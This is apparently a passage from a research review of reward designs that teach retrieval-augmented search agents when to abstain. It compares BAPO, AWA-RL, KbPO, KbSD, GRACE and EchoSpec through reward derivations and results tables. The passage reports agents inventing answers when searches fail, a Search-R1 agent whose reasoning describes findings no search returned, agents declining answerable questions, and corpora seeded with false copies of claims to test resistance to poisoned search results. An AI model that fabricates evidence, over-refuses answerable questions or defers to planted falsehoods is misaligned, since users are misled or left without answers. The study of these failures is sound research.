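| γ | From scratch: accuracy | Precision | Declined | After a warm start: accuracy | Precision | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.2% | 47.5% | 36.0% | 45.8% | 73.8% | 38.3% |
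| 0.5 | 38.1% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 48.4% | 69.9% | 30.6% |
| 0.25 | 44.1% | 58.1% | 26.9% | 50.9% | 66.4% | 22.5% |
| 0.2 | 45.9% | 59.1% | 24.6% | 52.9% | 66.2% | 19.2% |
| 0.125 | 48.7% | 53.7% | 10.4% | 54.5% | 62.8% | 12.5% |
| 0 | 49.3% | 50.0% | 1.7% | 55.2% | 55.9% | 1.2% |

The team prefers γ = 0.2 after a warm start, which gives an accuracy of 0.529 and a precision of 0.662. Compared with no reward for declining, precision is 10.3 points higher and accuracy is 2.3 points lower. The team's summary measure, RA-F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision, and it rises from 0.556 to 0.585. The abstract reports this gain as 2.9%, which is the difference in percentage points, and the introduction reports it as 5.2%, which is the increase relative to 0.556.

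AWA-RL succeeded most clearly in the runs from scratch. A fixed reward of 0.05 had made that agent decline every question, but with AWA-RL it kept answering at every value of γ, and its abstention rate settled within 20 to 30 steps.

AWA-RL's advantage over fixed rewards was much smaller after a warm start. With a fixed reward of 0.2, the agent declined 23.9% of questions and had an accuracy of 48.8%. Interpolating between the rows above gives AWA-RL an accuracy of about 50.5% at the same abstention rate, an advantage of about 1.7 points. With a fixed reward of 0.4, the agent declined 33.8% of questions, and AWA-RL's advantage at that rate is only 0.4 points.

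These results don't show whether setting the reward by question helps, because the team reported no run with only the question-specific reward or only the batch correction. A fixed reward with the same correction might have been just as stable. In groups without a right answer, GRPO's division cancels the size of the reward but not its sign, so once the correction makes the reward negative, training discourages declining even in those groups.

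The results for individual question sets also raise doubts. The accuracy column shows the change from no reward for declining to γ = 0.2.

| Question set | After a warm start: accuracy | Precision | Declined | From scratch: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 39.2% → 39.5% | 45.8% | 13.7% | 38.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.1% → 50.8% | 77.1% | 34.1% | 16.3% |
| HotpotQA | 67.4% → 68.4% | 75.7% | 9.7% | 18.7% |

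A reward for declining that rises with a question's difficulty should produce the most abstentions on MuSiQue, and it did when the agent was trained from scratch. After a warm start, the agent declined 2WikiMultiHopQA questions two and a half times as often as MuSiQue questions, and all of its loss in accuracy came from 2WikiMultiHopQA. It still answered most MuSiQue questions, and more than half of those answers were wrong. The fixed reward of 0.2 had produced the same imbalance, and setting the reward question by question did not correct it.

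One reason may be that a model doesn't learn about each question separately. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that when a small model was trained on school mathematics problems, its success rate on a problem didn't fully determine whether it declined that problem.

### Labeling hard questions hopeless too early

Both methods use past failures to judge that a question is too hard, but an agent in training is still improving. When Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward for correctness alone, its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 45.1%, so about one question in six went from wrong to right. Rewarding the model for declining those questions at the start could have kept it from learning to answer them.

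*Honesty Is a Race* shows how much the timing matters. The model could answer or decline but not search, and at the start about 70% of its attempted answers were right. With a penalty that put the answering threshold at 0.75, its accuracy on attempted problems passed the threshold within 40 steps and it kept answering. With the threshold at 0.90, its accuracy had reached only 0.77 to 0.80 when it began to answer less often, and it had stopped answering altogether by step 80 at the latest. Accuracy rose in much the same way at a low penalty, where the model hardly ever declined, so the improvement didn't come only from skipping hard problems.

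Liu and colleagues also tried applying BAPO's test only once, before any training. They sampled eight rollouts per question from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned it on its correct answers and, for questions with no correct answer, on its abstentions. Average accuracy fell to 21.7%, compared with 39.1% when they only told the untrained model that it could decline. The fine-tuned model declined 64–70% of questions on three of the four sets. This kind of fine-tuning differs from reinforcement learning in other ways, but the result shows how much harm labels set before training can do.

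BAPO limits this harm by waiting for the validation score to level off and by retesting each question whenever it comes up. The wait can still end too early, because a score can stall for five steps and then improve, and an average score can level off while the agent is still making progress on its hardest questions.

AWA-RL measures p once, in advance. *SAAS* warns against doing this for search decisions, because labels from the starting model stop matching the model as it learns. Suppose the agent succeeds on a question 25% of the time when the team measures p. With γ = 1, declining earns 0.75, so without the batch correction, answering is the better choice only once the agent succeeds more than 75% of the time. With γ = 0.2, declining earns 0.24, so any real improvement makes answering the better choice. A low γ therefore makes an outdated estimate much less harmful, which may be a better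 explanation of why a low γ works than the one the AWA-RL paper gives.

The run from scratch with γ = 1 fits this account. That agent declined 36% of questions, yet only 47.5% of its answers were right, compared with 50.0% for the agent that declined almost nothing. Declining that many questions should have raised its precision, so it had evidently not learned to search or answer as well. After a warm start, γ = 1 did raise precision. The agent had less left to learn in that case, since correctness-only training raised its accuracy only from 53.0% to 55.2%.

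AWA-RL removed questions that the model failed in every trial rollout. This keeps the agent from learning to decline questions that only looked hopeless, but it also gives the agent no practice on the questions where declining is most clearly right.

Updating p during training helps only partly. *TIAR* (2026) gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and calculates the reward for declining from the current group of attempts at the question. Declining earns 1 if every attempt in the group fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all do. This reward adjusts as the agent improves, but it is still highest for declining a question that the agent has not yet begun to solve.

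Some questions may keep their label for reasons mostly unrelated to difficulty. The AWA-RL paper notes that language models tend to know less about minority cultures and less widely spoken languages. An agent that learns to decline wherever it used to fail could respond "not enough information" unusually often to people who ask about those subjects.

### One reward for lucky and unlucky searches

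A search agent faces its hardest decision when its searches have failed on a question they could have answered. Neither method sets a good reward for declining in that case, because both give the same reward every time the agent declines a given question, whatever its searches found.

On question B from the earlier derivation, for example, an agent that makes up to three searches and always answers is right 66% of the time. It is right 90% of the time when it finds the evidence and 20% of the time when it has to guess.

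On questions like B, almost every group of eight rollouts contains a right answer, so declining earns nothing under BAPO and the reward is the same as a correctness-only one. A rollout that searches three times, finds nothing and declines gets the same negative advantage as one that invents a wrong answer. One invented answer in five is right by luck and gets a positive advantage.

Under AWA-RL, p is 0.66. With γ = 0.2, declining earns 1 − 0.66^0.2, or 0.08, and guessing earns 0.20, so the agent earns more by inventing an answer whenever its searches fail. With γ = 1, declining earns 0.34, so the agent answers when it has the evidence and declines when it doesn't. The team's preferred setting, γ = 0.2, is therefore wrong here unless the batch correction raises the reward for declining. A fixed reward of 0.5 would also lead to the right decision, because it lies between 0.2 and 0.9.

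The opposite mistake occurs on questions where most rollouts fail. Under BAPO, when all eight rollouts fail, an abstention earns its reward even if the agent never searched or had already retrieved the passage with the answer.

One component of AWA-RL's reward does depend on what a rollout found. A second language model scores how much of the necessary evidence the agent cites and how many of its citations are redundant or irrelevant. AWA-RL standardizes each score within the group, then adds them with weights of 3 for coverage, 2 for the outcome and −1 for poor citations. This rewards good searching more heavily than a right answer. But the agent can earn the coverage score whether it answers or declines, so that score doesn't directly reward answering when it has the evidence and declining when it doesn't.

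### Searching remains free

Neither reward includes a penalty for searching. An agent that abstains gets the same reward whether it has searched many times or not at all, provided it stays within the maximum number of searches or turns. It therefore has no reason to avoid searches that can't help or to search properly before it abstains.

In published transcripts, the 14-billion-parameter BAPO agent searched once for *Winds of the Pampas*, found only other films set in the region, and declined with two of its three permitted searches unused. Declining was better than answering "Shanghai", as the agent rewarded only for correctness did, but one more search with different wording might have found the film.

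The AWA-RL agent had to follow a longer chain of clues to find the total length of the highways in a Chinese city. It made six searches, identified the city as Nanjing and found a figure for highway density but no total length. It considered estimating the length from the density, which gave 338 kilometers, but decided that the passages didn't support an estimate and answered "not enough information". Its last search was about highways in Beijing, the wrong city, but the reward didn't penalize that search.

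## Teaching the agent to recognize a failed search

To decline after a failed search, an agent has to notice that the search failed. This is difficult because search engines return the closest passages they have, even when none contains the answer. BAPO and AWA-RL do little to teach this skill, because their rewards for declining depend on the question and not on what the agent's searches found. Other researchers have made the reward depend on the evidence, mostly by removing the evidence for some training questions.

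### Noticing a failure and acting on it

An agent may answer after a failed search because it didn't notice the failure, or because it would have answered anyway. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) separated these causes by giving existing agents a search tool that could report its own failures. They deleted the evidence for 257 Natural Questions and 300 HotpotQA questions from a Wikipedia index. In some runs the tool returned the closest remaining passages as usual, and in others it returned a short message saying it had found no reliable results. The table averages the two question sets.

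| Agent | Declined, ordinary results | Declined, with the message | Right from memory, with the message | Wrong, with the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 11% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 33% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 45% | 47% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 5% | 94% |

The two Qwen3 models could decline but mostly did not recognize when they should. The message made Search-R1 search more, from about three times per question to about five, but it still answered instead of declining. In 72% of the runs where it then answered wrongly, its written reasoning described a finding that no search had returned.

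The two larger Claude models answered from memory, and Opus 5.5 was right almost as often as it was wrong. A reward that treats declining as the only correct response to a deleted-evidence question would count those right answers as errors. A failed search is a good reason to decline only if the agent doesn't already know the answer.

### Adding unanswerable questions

The crudest way to teach an agent to decline is to mix unanswerable questions into its training and accept "I don't know" as their correct answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) did this with mathematics problems and tested whether the trained models also declined factual questions such as where all aliens are located. *To Answer or to Abstain* applied the method to search agents as a baseline for AWA-RL. Unanswerable questions made up 10–30% of the training set, and the reward was 1 for a correct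 response and 0 for anything else.

Such a mixture acts like a reward for declining. Suppose a share u of the questions is unanswerable and the agent can't tell which. Declining earns u on average. An answer that would be right with probability p on an answerable question earns (1 − u)p. The agent should therefore decline when

p < u/(1 − u)

With 10%, 20% and 30% unanswerable questions, this threshold is 0.11, 0.25 and 0.43.

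The last column of the next table shows the score per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates, with one point deducted for each wrong answer.

| Training | Unanswerable questions | Accuracy | Declined | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0% | 47.2% | 0.5% | −5 |
| | 10% | 48.3% | 6.0% | 3 |
| | 20% | 42.5% | 29.3% | 14 |
| | 30% | 30.5% | 52.2% | 13 |
| After a warm start | 0% | 54.4% | 0.2% | 9 |
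| | 10% | 54.5% | 0.1% | 9 |
| | 20% | 55.1% | 0.4% | 11 |
| | 30% | 55.7% | 1.8% | 13 |

The same training set produced one agent that declined 52.2% of the test questions and another that declined almost none. These questions came from the ordinary validation sets and have answers, so the 52.2% doesn't measure how well the first agent spotted unanswerable questions. Its accuracy was 16.7 points lower than that of an agent trained without unanswerable questions, which suggests that it could have answered about a third of the questions it declined.

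The warm start probably removed the behavior the reward was supposed to reinforce, because the example transcripts used for it all ended in a successful answer. If a model declines 0.1% of the time, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 rollouts contain an abstention, and on unanswerable questions the other groups provide no training signal for GRPO. BAPO had the same problem in the run without a minimum abstention rate.

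The team also included refusals in the warm start, without reinforcement learning afterwards. When 10%, 20% and 30% of the examples ended in a refusal, the agent declined 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of the test questions, respectively. Tripling the share of refusals made no clear difference, so this method also gives the designer little control over how often the agent declines.

### Removing evidence from answerable questions

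Another weakness of unanswerable questions is that an agent can learn to recognize them by their wording, if it is distinctive, and decline them without looking at its search results. Using ordinary questions and deleting the evidence for them avoids this.

It also solves the problem that BAPO and AWA-RL have with question B from the earlier derivation, where the evidence exists 70% of the time. Suppose declining earns 1 when the evidence is missing and 0 when it exists. After three failed searches, the evidence is missing with probability 0.87, so declining has an expected reward of 0.87. Guessing from memory has an expected reward of 0.03, because a guess earns nothing if the evidence is missing. After a successful search, declining earns 0 and answering earns 0.90. The agent therefore has a reason to decline the question in rollouts where its searches fail and answer it in rollouts where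 a search succeeds.

When a designer removes the supporting passages from an example, the passages that replace them must be plausible. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRACE* that if the replacements are random, the model only has to notice that they are off the subject. They instead ran each question through several search engines. In half of the resulting examples, they replaced the supporting passages with distracting ones, and in the other half they made sure the supporting passages were present. Every example had the same number of passages, so the model couldn't use the length of the list as a clue.

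GRACE rewards the model in stages. A response in the right format earns 0.5. The model must then declare whether the evidence is sufficient, and a correct declaration earns another 1. Only a model that correctly declares the evidence sufficient can earn more, for quoting the right sentences and giving the right answer. A model that correctly declares the evidence insufficient may still offer an answer from memory with a warning, but that answer doesn't affect the reward.

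Most of this reward depends on whether the model judges the evidence correctly. If the quotation and the answer can add up to 1 more point, a model that would get both right should declare the evidence sufficient whenever the probability that it is sufficient exceeds one-third. A wrong answer has no separate penalty, so the model keeps its 1.5 points as long as the evidence was sufficient.

In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) combined a reward for correct answers and refusals with a reward for using the documents. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with PPO on multi-hop questions, including copies in which distractors replaced all the relevant documents. A right answer, or a refusal when the evidence is missing, earns a bonus that grows from 3 to 7 during training. Anything else, including a needless refusal, loses the same amount. The second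 reward is a ranking model's score for how relevant the model's reasoning is to the question, minus its score for the most relevant single document. This should favor reasoning that combines facts from several documents.

The next table averages four question sets. In the second column, the prompt contains both the evidence and distractors.

| Llama-3.2-3B | Refused, evidence missing | Refused, evidence present | Difference | Accuracy, evidence present |
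|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7% | 17.0% | 45.7 | 40.0% |
| Trained without the relevance reward | 94.6% | 46.9% | 47.7 | 44.1% |
| Trained with it | 90.3% | 36.3% | 54.0 | 53.5% |

The simpler training does best in the first column, but it raised both refusal rates by about the same amount, so the model had mostly become more willing to refuse. The relevance reward improved the model's ability to tell the two situations apart by a further 6 points and its accuracy by 9 points.

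The full method was trained on BeerQA, where it refused 95.8% of questions without evidence and 16.2% of those with it. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions often depend on steps that no document states, it refused 99.3% of questions without evidence and 85.6% of those with it. The model had apparently learned to look for an explicit statement of the answer, which works poorly when the answer must be inferred.

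In both studies, a program supplies the passages and the model only judges them, so the model always has the evidence if it exists. A search agent has to find the evidence itself and may miss it.

### KbPO: four situations and four behaviors

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Within?*, extended this idea to agents that search for themselves. Their method, Knowledge boundary Policy Optimization (KbPO), checks whether the searches in each rollout returned useful passages, and adds a check of whether the model's memory is reliable on the question.

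The untrained model answers the question five times without searching, and its memory counts as reliable if at least three answers are right. A language model acting as judge scores the retrieved passages from 0 to 1, and they count as useful if they score 0.5 or more. The judge also reads the agent's summary of its searches and classifies what the agent did. Each of the four combinations of reliable or unreliable memory with useful or unhelpful passages has its own prescribed behavior.

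| Passages useful? | Memory reliable? | Prescribed behavior | Reward for following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Combine both | +1.0 |
| Yes | No | Rely on the search | +1.0 |
| No | Yes | Rely on memory | +0.2 |
| No | No | Decline | +0.5 |

The paper's main formula gives +α for the prescribed behavior and −α for any other, but its appendix gives the unequal values in the table, with penalties of 0.5 for ignoring useful passages and 1 for answering when neither source is good. These rewards are added to an ordinary F1 reward for the answer. Feng and colleagues report that rebalancing the rewards for declining and for trusting memory lowered the error rate on TriviaQA from 94.9% to 64.0%, so the exact values matter a good deal.

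Unlike BAPO and AWA-RL, KbPO can reward declining in an unlucky rollout and answering in a lucky one on the same question. It would also let a model like Opus 5.5 answer from memory when its searches fail. But both tests have weaknesses.

The cutoff for useful passages looks too low. The judge's instructions define a score of 0.5 as partial information that is insufficient to answer the question, yet 0.5 is enough to pass. An agent that found only one of the two facts it needed and declined to answer would be penalized for declining.

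A model can easily pass the memory test by luck when a question offers two choices. In one published example, the agent had to say which of two films had the younger director. Its search returned an article about an award for medical directors. The agent noted that the article was irrelevant and named the correct film, which the paper presents as justified trust in memory. A model that picked at random between two films would be right in at least three of five tries on half of all such questions, and KbPO would then label its memory reliable. Questions that compare two things are common in 2WikiMultiHopQA, one of the two sources of KbPO's training questions.

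A search can also fail because the agent wrote a poor query. In another example, the agent had to name the child of the director of the 1988 film *Evidence*. It sent one long query, got an article about a musician called Evidence, and answered "I don't know". The paper presents this as an appropriate refusal. Searching first for the film's director might have led to the answer, but the reward depends only on the passages retrieved, so declining is the prescribed behavior even after a poor search. The agent still has some reason to search well, because using good passages earns a larger reward, but only if some of its rollouts succeed.

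#### What the published score measures

The main results use a failure rate, which is 100 minus the sum of the F1 score and the percentage of questions declined. The caption refers to correct refusals, but the figures add up only if every refusal counts as a success. On MuSiQue, for example, the 3-billion-parameter agent had an F1 score of 13.0% and declined 25.6% of questions, which gives the published failure rate of 61.4%. An agent that declined every question would therefore have a failure rate of 0, the best possible.

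By this measure, KbPO lowered the average failure rate over nine question sets from Search-R1's 72.2% to 64.3% with the 3-billion-parameter model, and from 69.3% to 58.0% with the 7-billion-parameter one. For the smaller model, Feng and colleagues also reported KbPO's average F1, 21.6%, and the share of questions it declined, 14.1%. If Search-R1 declined almost nothing, as in other tests, its average F1 would have been about 27.8%. KbPO's F1 would then be about 6 points lower, with about 8 fewer failures per 100 questions, which is worthwhile only if the wrong-answer penalty is above about 0.8.

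The agent also did not decline most often where it was weakest. It declined 16.1% of TriviaQA questions, where its F1 was 44.0%, but only 7.8% of PopQA questions, where its F1 was 19.1%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it declined 2.8% with an F1 of 26.7%. The paper describes refusal rates as rising with difficulty. They did rise on MuSiQue and other very hard sets, but the pattern is unclear across the easier sets.

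### KbSD: supervising the reasoning as well

A single reward at the end of a rollout can indicate that the agent should have declined, but it doesn't show how to reach that decision. *KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) adds examples of this reasoning to KbPO's rewards. During training, a second copy of the model acts as a teacher. With each question, it receives a hint containing the memory score, the retrieval score, the correct answer and the prescribed behavior. The student works without the hint and learns, token by token, to reason like the teacher.

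The student can learn from the teacher in two ways. In forward learning, it imitates the teacher's transcripts, which exposes it to the full variety of the teacher's reasoning. In reverse learning, it writes its own transcripts, and training discourages tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, which narrows the student's behavior. KbSD uses forward learning for declining, because there are many sensible ways to conclude that the evidence is missing, and reverse learning for combining memory with search. It mixes the two for the remaining situations. A separate penalty discourages declining whenever the prescribed behavior is to answer.

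KbSD lowered the average on KbPO's failure measure from 64.3% to 47.6% with the 3-billion-parameter model and from 58.0% to 41.2% with the 7-billion-parameter model. These reductions are large, but the published results don't separate F1 from refusals. An agent that gave the same right answers as before and declined another 17% of questions would show the same reductions.

The ablation study has a similar gap. On five question sets, the average failure rate was 46.5% for the full method and 61.9% without the teacher. But every figure for the version without the teacher is identical to the one published for KbPO, which also lacked the penalty for needless refusals, so the comparison may not isolate what the teacher added. The direction of learning had a clear effect, with average failure rates of 49.1% for forward learning alone and 64.3% for reverse learning alone.

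A teacher that has the answer can also write more confident reasoning than the student can justify. Neither method penalizes searches. In one of KbSD's examples, the agent searched ten times before answering that the submarine HMAS *AE1* belonged to the Royal Australian Navy, even though the question mentioned that another HMAS vessel belonged to that navy.

### EchoSpec: false copies and missing evidence

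KbPO's judge checks whether passages contain the requested information, so a false claim can pass as easily as a true one. A search that returns only false claims has also failed, although it looks successful. False claims caused many of the failures in the agents that Yang and colleagues studied.

One of their test questions was when the person who employed William Flannery as an architect entered the publishing business. Wikipedia's article on Flannery names his employer as William Randolph Hearst, and the article on Hearst gives the year as 1887. Yang and colleagues added eight short pages that gave it as 1890. Search-R1 sent one query about Flannery, received three of these pages and answered 1890. The EchoSpec agent saw the false pages too, but also found the article on Flannery. It looked up Hearst's biography, then searched for his entry into publishing, found the original article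 and answered 1887.

#### The altered corpora

EchoSpec trains the agent on each question with the ordinary corpus and with altered versions of it. The alterations are of five kinds:

- Extra paraphrases of the original evidence, which leave the right answer unchanged.
- Copies of a false claim, with the original evidence still in place. The right answer is again unchanged.
- Copies of a true claim that gives no support for itself. These match the false copies word for word apart from the answer.
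- Rewritten evidence, in which the original passage now gives a different answer. The agent should report the new one.
- Deleted evidence, where the agent should decline.

The matching true and false claims prevent the agent from learning that repeated or unsupported claims are always false, so it has to look for the original passage. Rewritten evidence keeps it from relying on memory instead. The agent therefore learns to trust one kind of source, whether or not that source is accurate.

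#### The warm start

An untrained model rarely searches beyond the first plausible claim, so reinforcement learning has few good rollouts to reinforce. Yang and colleagues therefore had a 32-billion-parameter model write example transcripts, giving it a temporary note that named the chain of articles leading to the answer. A program kept a transcript only if the model retrieved the original evidence and answered correctly or, when the evidence had been deleted, declined after at least three searches. Each article the model looked up also had to be named in the question or an earlier passage, and the model's reasoning could not mention the note.

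This left 3,582 transcripts, 246 of which end in an abstention. Those few are enough that the agent still sometimes declines when reinforcement learning begins, unlike the warm-started agent in the experiment with unanswerable questions.

#### The reward

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, original evidence retrieved | 1 |
| Right answer, original evidence not retrieved | 0.25 |
| Declining when the evidence is deleted | 1 |
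| Declining when the evidence is in the corpus | 0 |
| Wrong answer, or any answer when the evidence is deleted | −0.1 |

The 0.25 is Yang and colleagues' α, and the 0.1 is the wrong-answer penalty λ.

The agent receives a bonus of 0.3 for retrieving the original passage and up to 0.15 for retrieving the articles that lead to it. It receives this bonus whether it then answers or declines, so the answering threshold stays at 0.09. Giving the bonus only when the agent answers would have lowered the threshold.

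That threshold assumes the agent knows the evidence is in the corpus. In training it doesn't know this, which makes declining much more attractive. Let d be the probability that the evidence is deleted. An agent that hasn't found the original passage, but is certain what it would contain, has an expected reward of 0.25(1 − d) − 0.1d for answering and d for declining. Declining is better when d is above 0.185.

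In EchoSpec's training, half of the rollouts use an altered corpus and a quarter of those have their evidence deleted, so d starts at 0.125. If the agent misses the evidence in half of the rollouts where it wasn't deleted, failing to find it raises d to 0.22. An ideal agent in that position would decline every time it failed to reach the original passage.

#### Resistance to false copies

Yang and colleagues tested the agents on 1,114 multi-hop questions. They measured deference, the share of questions that an agent answered correctly on the ordinary corpus but answered with the false claim when copies of that claim were present. The next table gives the results for agents built on Qwen2.5-7B with eight copies of the false claim.

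| Agent | Deference | Reached the evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Search-R1 | 69.1% | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| Exact-match reward, same questions | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% |
| EchoSpec without the warm start | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% |
| EchoSpec, warm start only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% |
| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |

The seven agents released by other groups, including Search-R1, deferred on 58.6–72.9% of questions. EchoSpec's rate was 28.9%, a large improvement, and it was 29.4% and 25.1% with two search engines not used in training. False copies still did considerable damage, since EchoSpec's accuracy on the ordinary corpus was 27.3%.

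The warm start was essential, and reinforcement learning then lowered deference by another 18 points. The finer parts of the reward made less difference. In single runs from the same random seed, deference was 32.4% with the full reward, 29.1% without the retrieval bonus and 31.1% without the lower reward for ungrounded answers, so removing either part did no clear harm. The lower reward did help when the copies were true, raising the share of those cases in which the agent reached the original evidence from 26.3% to 31.3%. The retrieval bonus lowered deference from 56.0% to 51.5% when the 7-billion-parameter model wrote its own warm-start examples.

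More searching alone is not enough. When Yang and colleagues forced Search-R1 to make at least three searches, it reached the evidence in 29.5% of cases, slightly more often than EchoSpec, but still deferred on 55.5%.

Some of what the agent learned was specific to the false claims it saw in training. One language model wrote the training claims and half of the test claims, and a different model wrote the other half. Deference was 19.0% on test claims from the first model and 38.8% on those from the second. Most of this gap arose when the agent had missed the original evidence. In those cases, it declined 30.6% of the time when the claims came from the first model and only 15.2% when they came from the second.

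#### Declining when the evidence is missing

EchoSpec was much less successful at teaching the agent when to decline. The Qwen2.5-7B agent declined 37.6% of questions with deleted evidence and 27.8% of the same questions with the evidence intact. This 9.8-point gap is about the same as in untrained models, and the untrained Qwen2.5-7B declined more of the deleted-evidence questions (49.2%). Exact-match training left that rate at only 1.4%, so EchoSpec restored much of the agent's tendency to decline but did not make the agent much more selective.

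The Llama-3.1-8B agent did better. In a single run, it declined 52.5% of questions with the evidence deleted and 25.0% with it intact. The untrained Llama had declined only 5.0% with the evidence deleted, so here the training did teach the model something new.

Some abstentions on the intact corpus are correct, because an agent that fails to find existing evidence should often decline. This is one reason the difference is smaller than the 54 points that Rajapakse and de Rijke measured, where the model always had the evidence if it existed. But it doesn't explain why the Qwen agent answered more than 60% of questions whose evidence was gone, even though the reward favored declining nearly all of them.

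A change to the search tool may have contributed. EchoSpec hides passages the agent has already seen, so that a repeated query returns new ones. When Yang and colleagues trained and tested the agent without this feature, it declined 50.1% of deleted-evidence questions. Seeing the same passages again may help the agent recognize that there is nothing more to find, whereas with new passages it keeps finding new candidates. They don't report how often this version declined with the evidence intact, so it may just have declined more overall.

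On seven ordinary question sets, EchoSpec's Qwen agent answered 74.2% of the questions and declined the rest. Its abstentions were fairly well placed, since Search-R1 was wrong on 77.9% of the questions EchoSpec declined, compared with 61.6% of all questions. EchoSpec answered 34.9% of all questions correctly and 47.1% of those it attempted. Search-R1, which answered every question, got 38.4% right. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and declining scores 0, EchoSpec scores about −4 per 100 questions and Search-R1 about −23. Declining every question would have scored higher than either, but EchoSpec was trained with a penalty of only 0.1.

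### What the designer has to know

EchoSpec, GRACE, and Rajapakse and de Rijke's method all require a record of which passages support each answer, which is easy to get for a benchmark and hard to get elsewhere. To delete evidence, EchoSpec also has to search the corpus repeatedly for other passages that reveal the answer. On the live web, a designer can't list every page that answers a question or remove those pages. A program could hide known pages from the agent's results, but if it missed one, the reward would penalize the agent for finding the correct answer there.

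KbPO and KbSD need a correct answer to test the model's memory and a judge to assess the passages. Feng and colleagues compared three large models as judges on 35,583 examples, and the judges' scores correlated at 0.87 or higher. The reward therefore depends less on which judge is used, but the judges could still share a mistake, such as accepting a false claim because it answers the question.

Chandradevan and colleagues tested how accurately several detectors could recognize a missing answer from the results of Qwen3-8B's searches alone. A fast detector that used only the search engine's relevance scores, with a target of at most 5% false alarms, flagged 16% of the Natural Questions questions whose evidence had been deleted and 37% of those from HotpotQA. A strict language-model judge flagged 61% and 71%, but also flagged 28% and 36% of the questions whose evidence was still in the index.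 Some of those false alarms may reflect poor queries.

Using such a judge to decide when to reward declining would be risky. Suppose that 20% of questions have no answer in the index, and the judge flags two-thirds of these and one-third of the rest. Only a third of the flagged questions would then be unanswerable. An agent rewarded for declining all of them would learn to give up on many questions that another search could have answered.

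The web also contains more varied falsehoods than EchoSpec's training does. Yang and colleagues note that rankings change, site owners manipulate them, and some sources that look authoritative are compromised. An agent trained on Wikipedia can treat the encyclopedia article as the original source, but for many questions on the web, no single page has that status.

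## Measuring whether the agent chose well

To compare trained agents, researchers often combine right answers, wrong answers and abstentions into one score. Any such score determines how heavily wrong answers count, even if its formula has no explicit penalty for them. Scores that penalize wrong answers differently can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

### Two scores built from accuracy and precision

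Liu and colleagues judged BAPO by a score they call reliability. If d is the abstention rate,

reliability = (1 − d) × precision + d × accuracy

Precision is accuracy divided by 1 − d, so the first term is just accuracy, and the formula simplifies to

reliability = accuracy × (1 + d)

An agent that never declines therefore has a reliability equal to its accuracy, however many wrong answers it gives. For small changes, one more right answer adds 1 + d to the score, one more abstention adds the agent's accuracy, and a wrong answer adds nothing. To raise its reliability, an agent should answer when its chance of being right is above accuracy/(1 + d). This is the answering threshold for a wrong-answer penalty of

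λ = accuracy/(1 + d − accuracy)

The penalty for a wrong answer therefore depends on how well the agent is already doing. For the 7-billion-parameter BAPO agent, it is about 1.06 on HotpotQA and about 0.31 on MuSiQue, the harder set, where the agent gives more wrong answers.

RA-F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision in *To Answer or to Abstain*, simplifies in the same way:

RA-F1 = accuracy/(1 − d/2)

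Here the threshold for answering is half the agent's own RA-F1. The preferred AWA-RL agent scored 0.585, so its threshold is 0.29, equivalent to a penalty of 0.41. Since RA-F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 0.5 and the penalty can't exceed 1. RA-F1 is therefore unsuitable for choosing an agent that should answer only when it is, say, 80% sure.

These implicit weights can change which agent ranks first. One example compares five of the trained 3-billion-parameter agents in the BAPO experiments: BAPO itself, three variants that lacked parts of the method, and one trained only for correctness. BAPO has the highest reliability of the five, at 51.3. The agent trained only for correctness scores 45.1, and the variant with a fixed reward of 0.5 for declining scores lowest, at 44.8. When the agents are instead scored with an explicit penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the fixed-reward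 variant ranks first.

The same thing happens in Yang and colleagues' tests on seven ordinary question sets. AutoRefine is a search agent that another group trained without a reward for declining. In MADAM-RAG, several copies of a model, here an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, debate the retrieved passages. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, give points per 100 questions.

| Agent | Right | Wrong | Declined | RA-F1 | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
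|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRefine | 44.7% | 55.3% | 0% | 44.7 | 39 | −11 |
| EchoSpec, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.9% | 39.3% | 25.8% | 40.1 | 31 | −4 |
| MADAM-RAG | 18.9% | 15.1% | 66.0% | 28.3 | 17 | 4 |

AutoRefine has the best RA-F1 of the three although it never declines. At a penalty of 1, the order is exactly reversed, and MADAM-RAG is the only one that does better than declining every question. EchoSpec comes first only for penalties between about 0.61 and 0.66. Even at 0.1, the penalty used to train it, AutoRefine beats it on these sets. (The EchoSpec agent built on Llama-3.1-8B does better than all three at a penalty of 1, with a score of 7.)

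### AWA-RL at stated penalties

The published results for AWA-RL are detailed enough to score its agents under any penalty λ for wrong answers. The next table covers four of the agents trained after a warm start. Each score is the percentage right minus λ times the percentage wrong. The reliability column and the scores at each λ are calculated from the published rates and are not results from the paper.

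| Agent | Right | Wrong | RA-F1 | Reliability | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for declining (γ = 0) | 55.2% | 43.6% | 0.556 | 0.559 | 50.8 | 33.4 | 11.6 | −32.0 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 0.585 | 0.631 | 50.1 | 39.0 | 25.0 | −2.9 |
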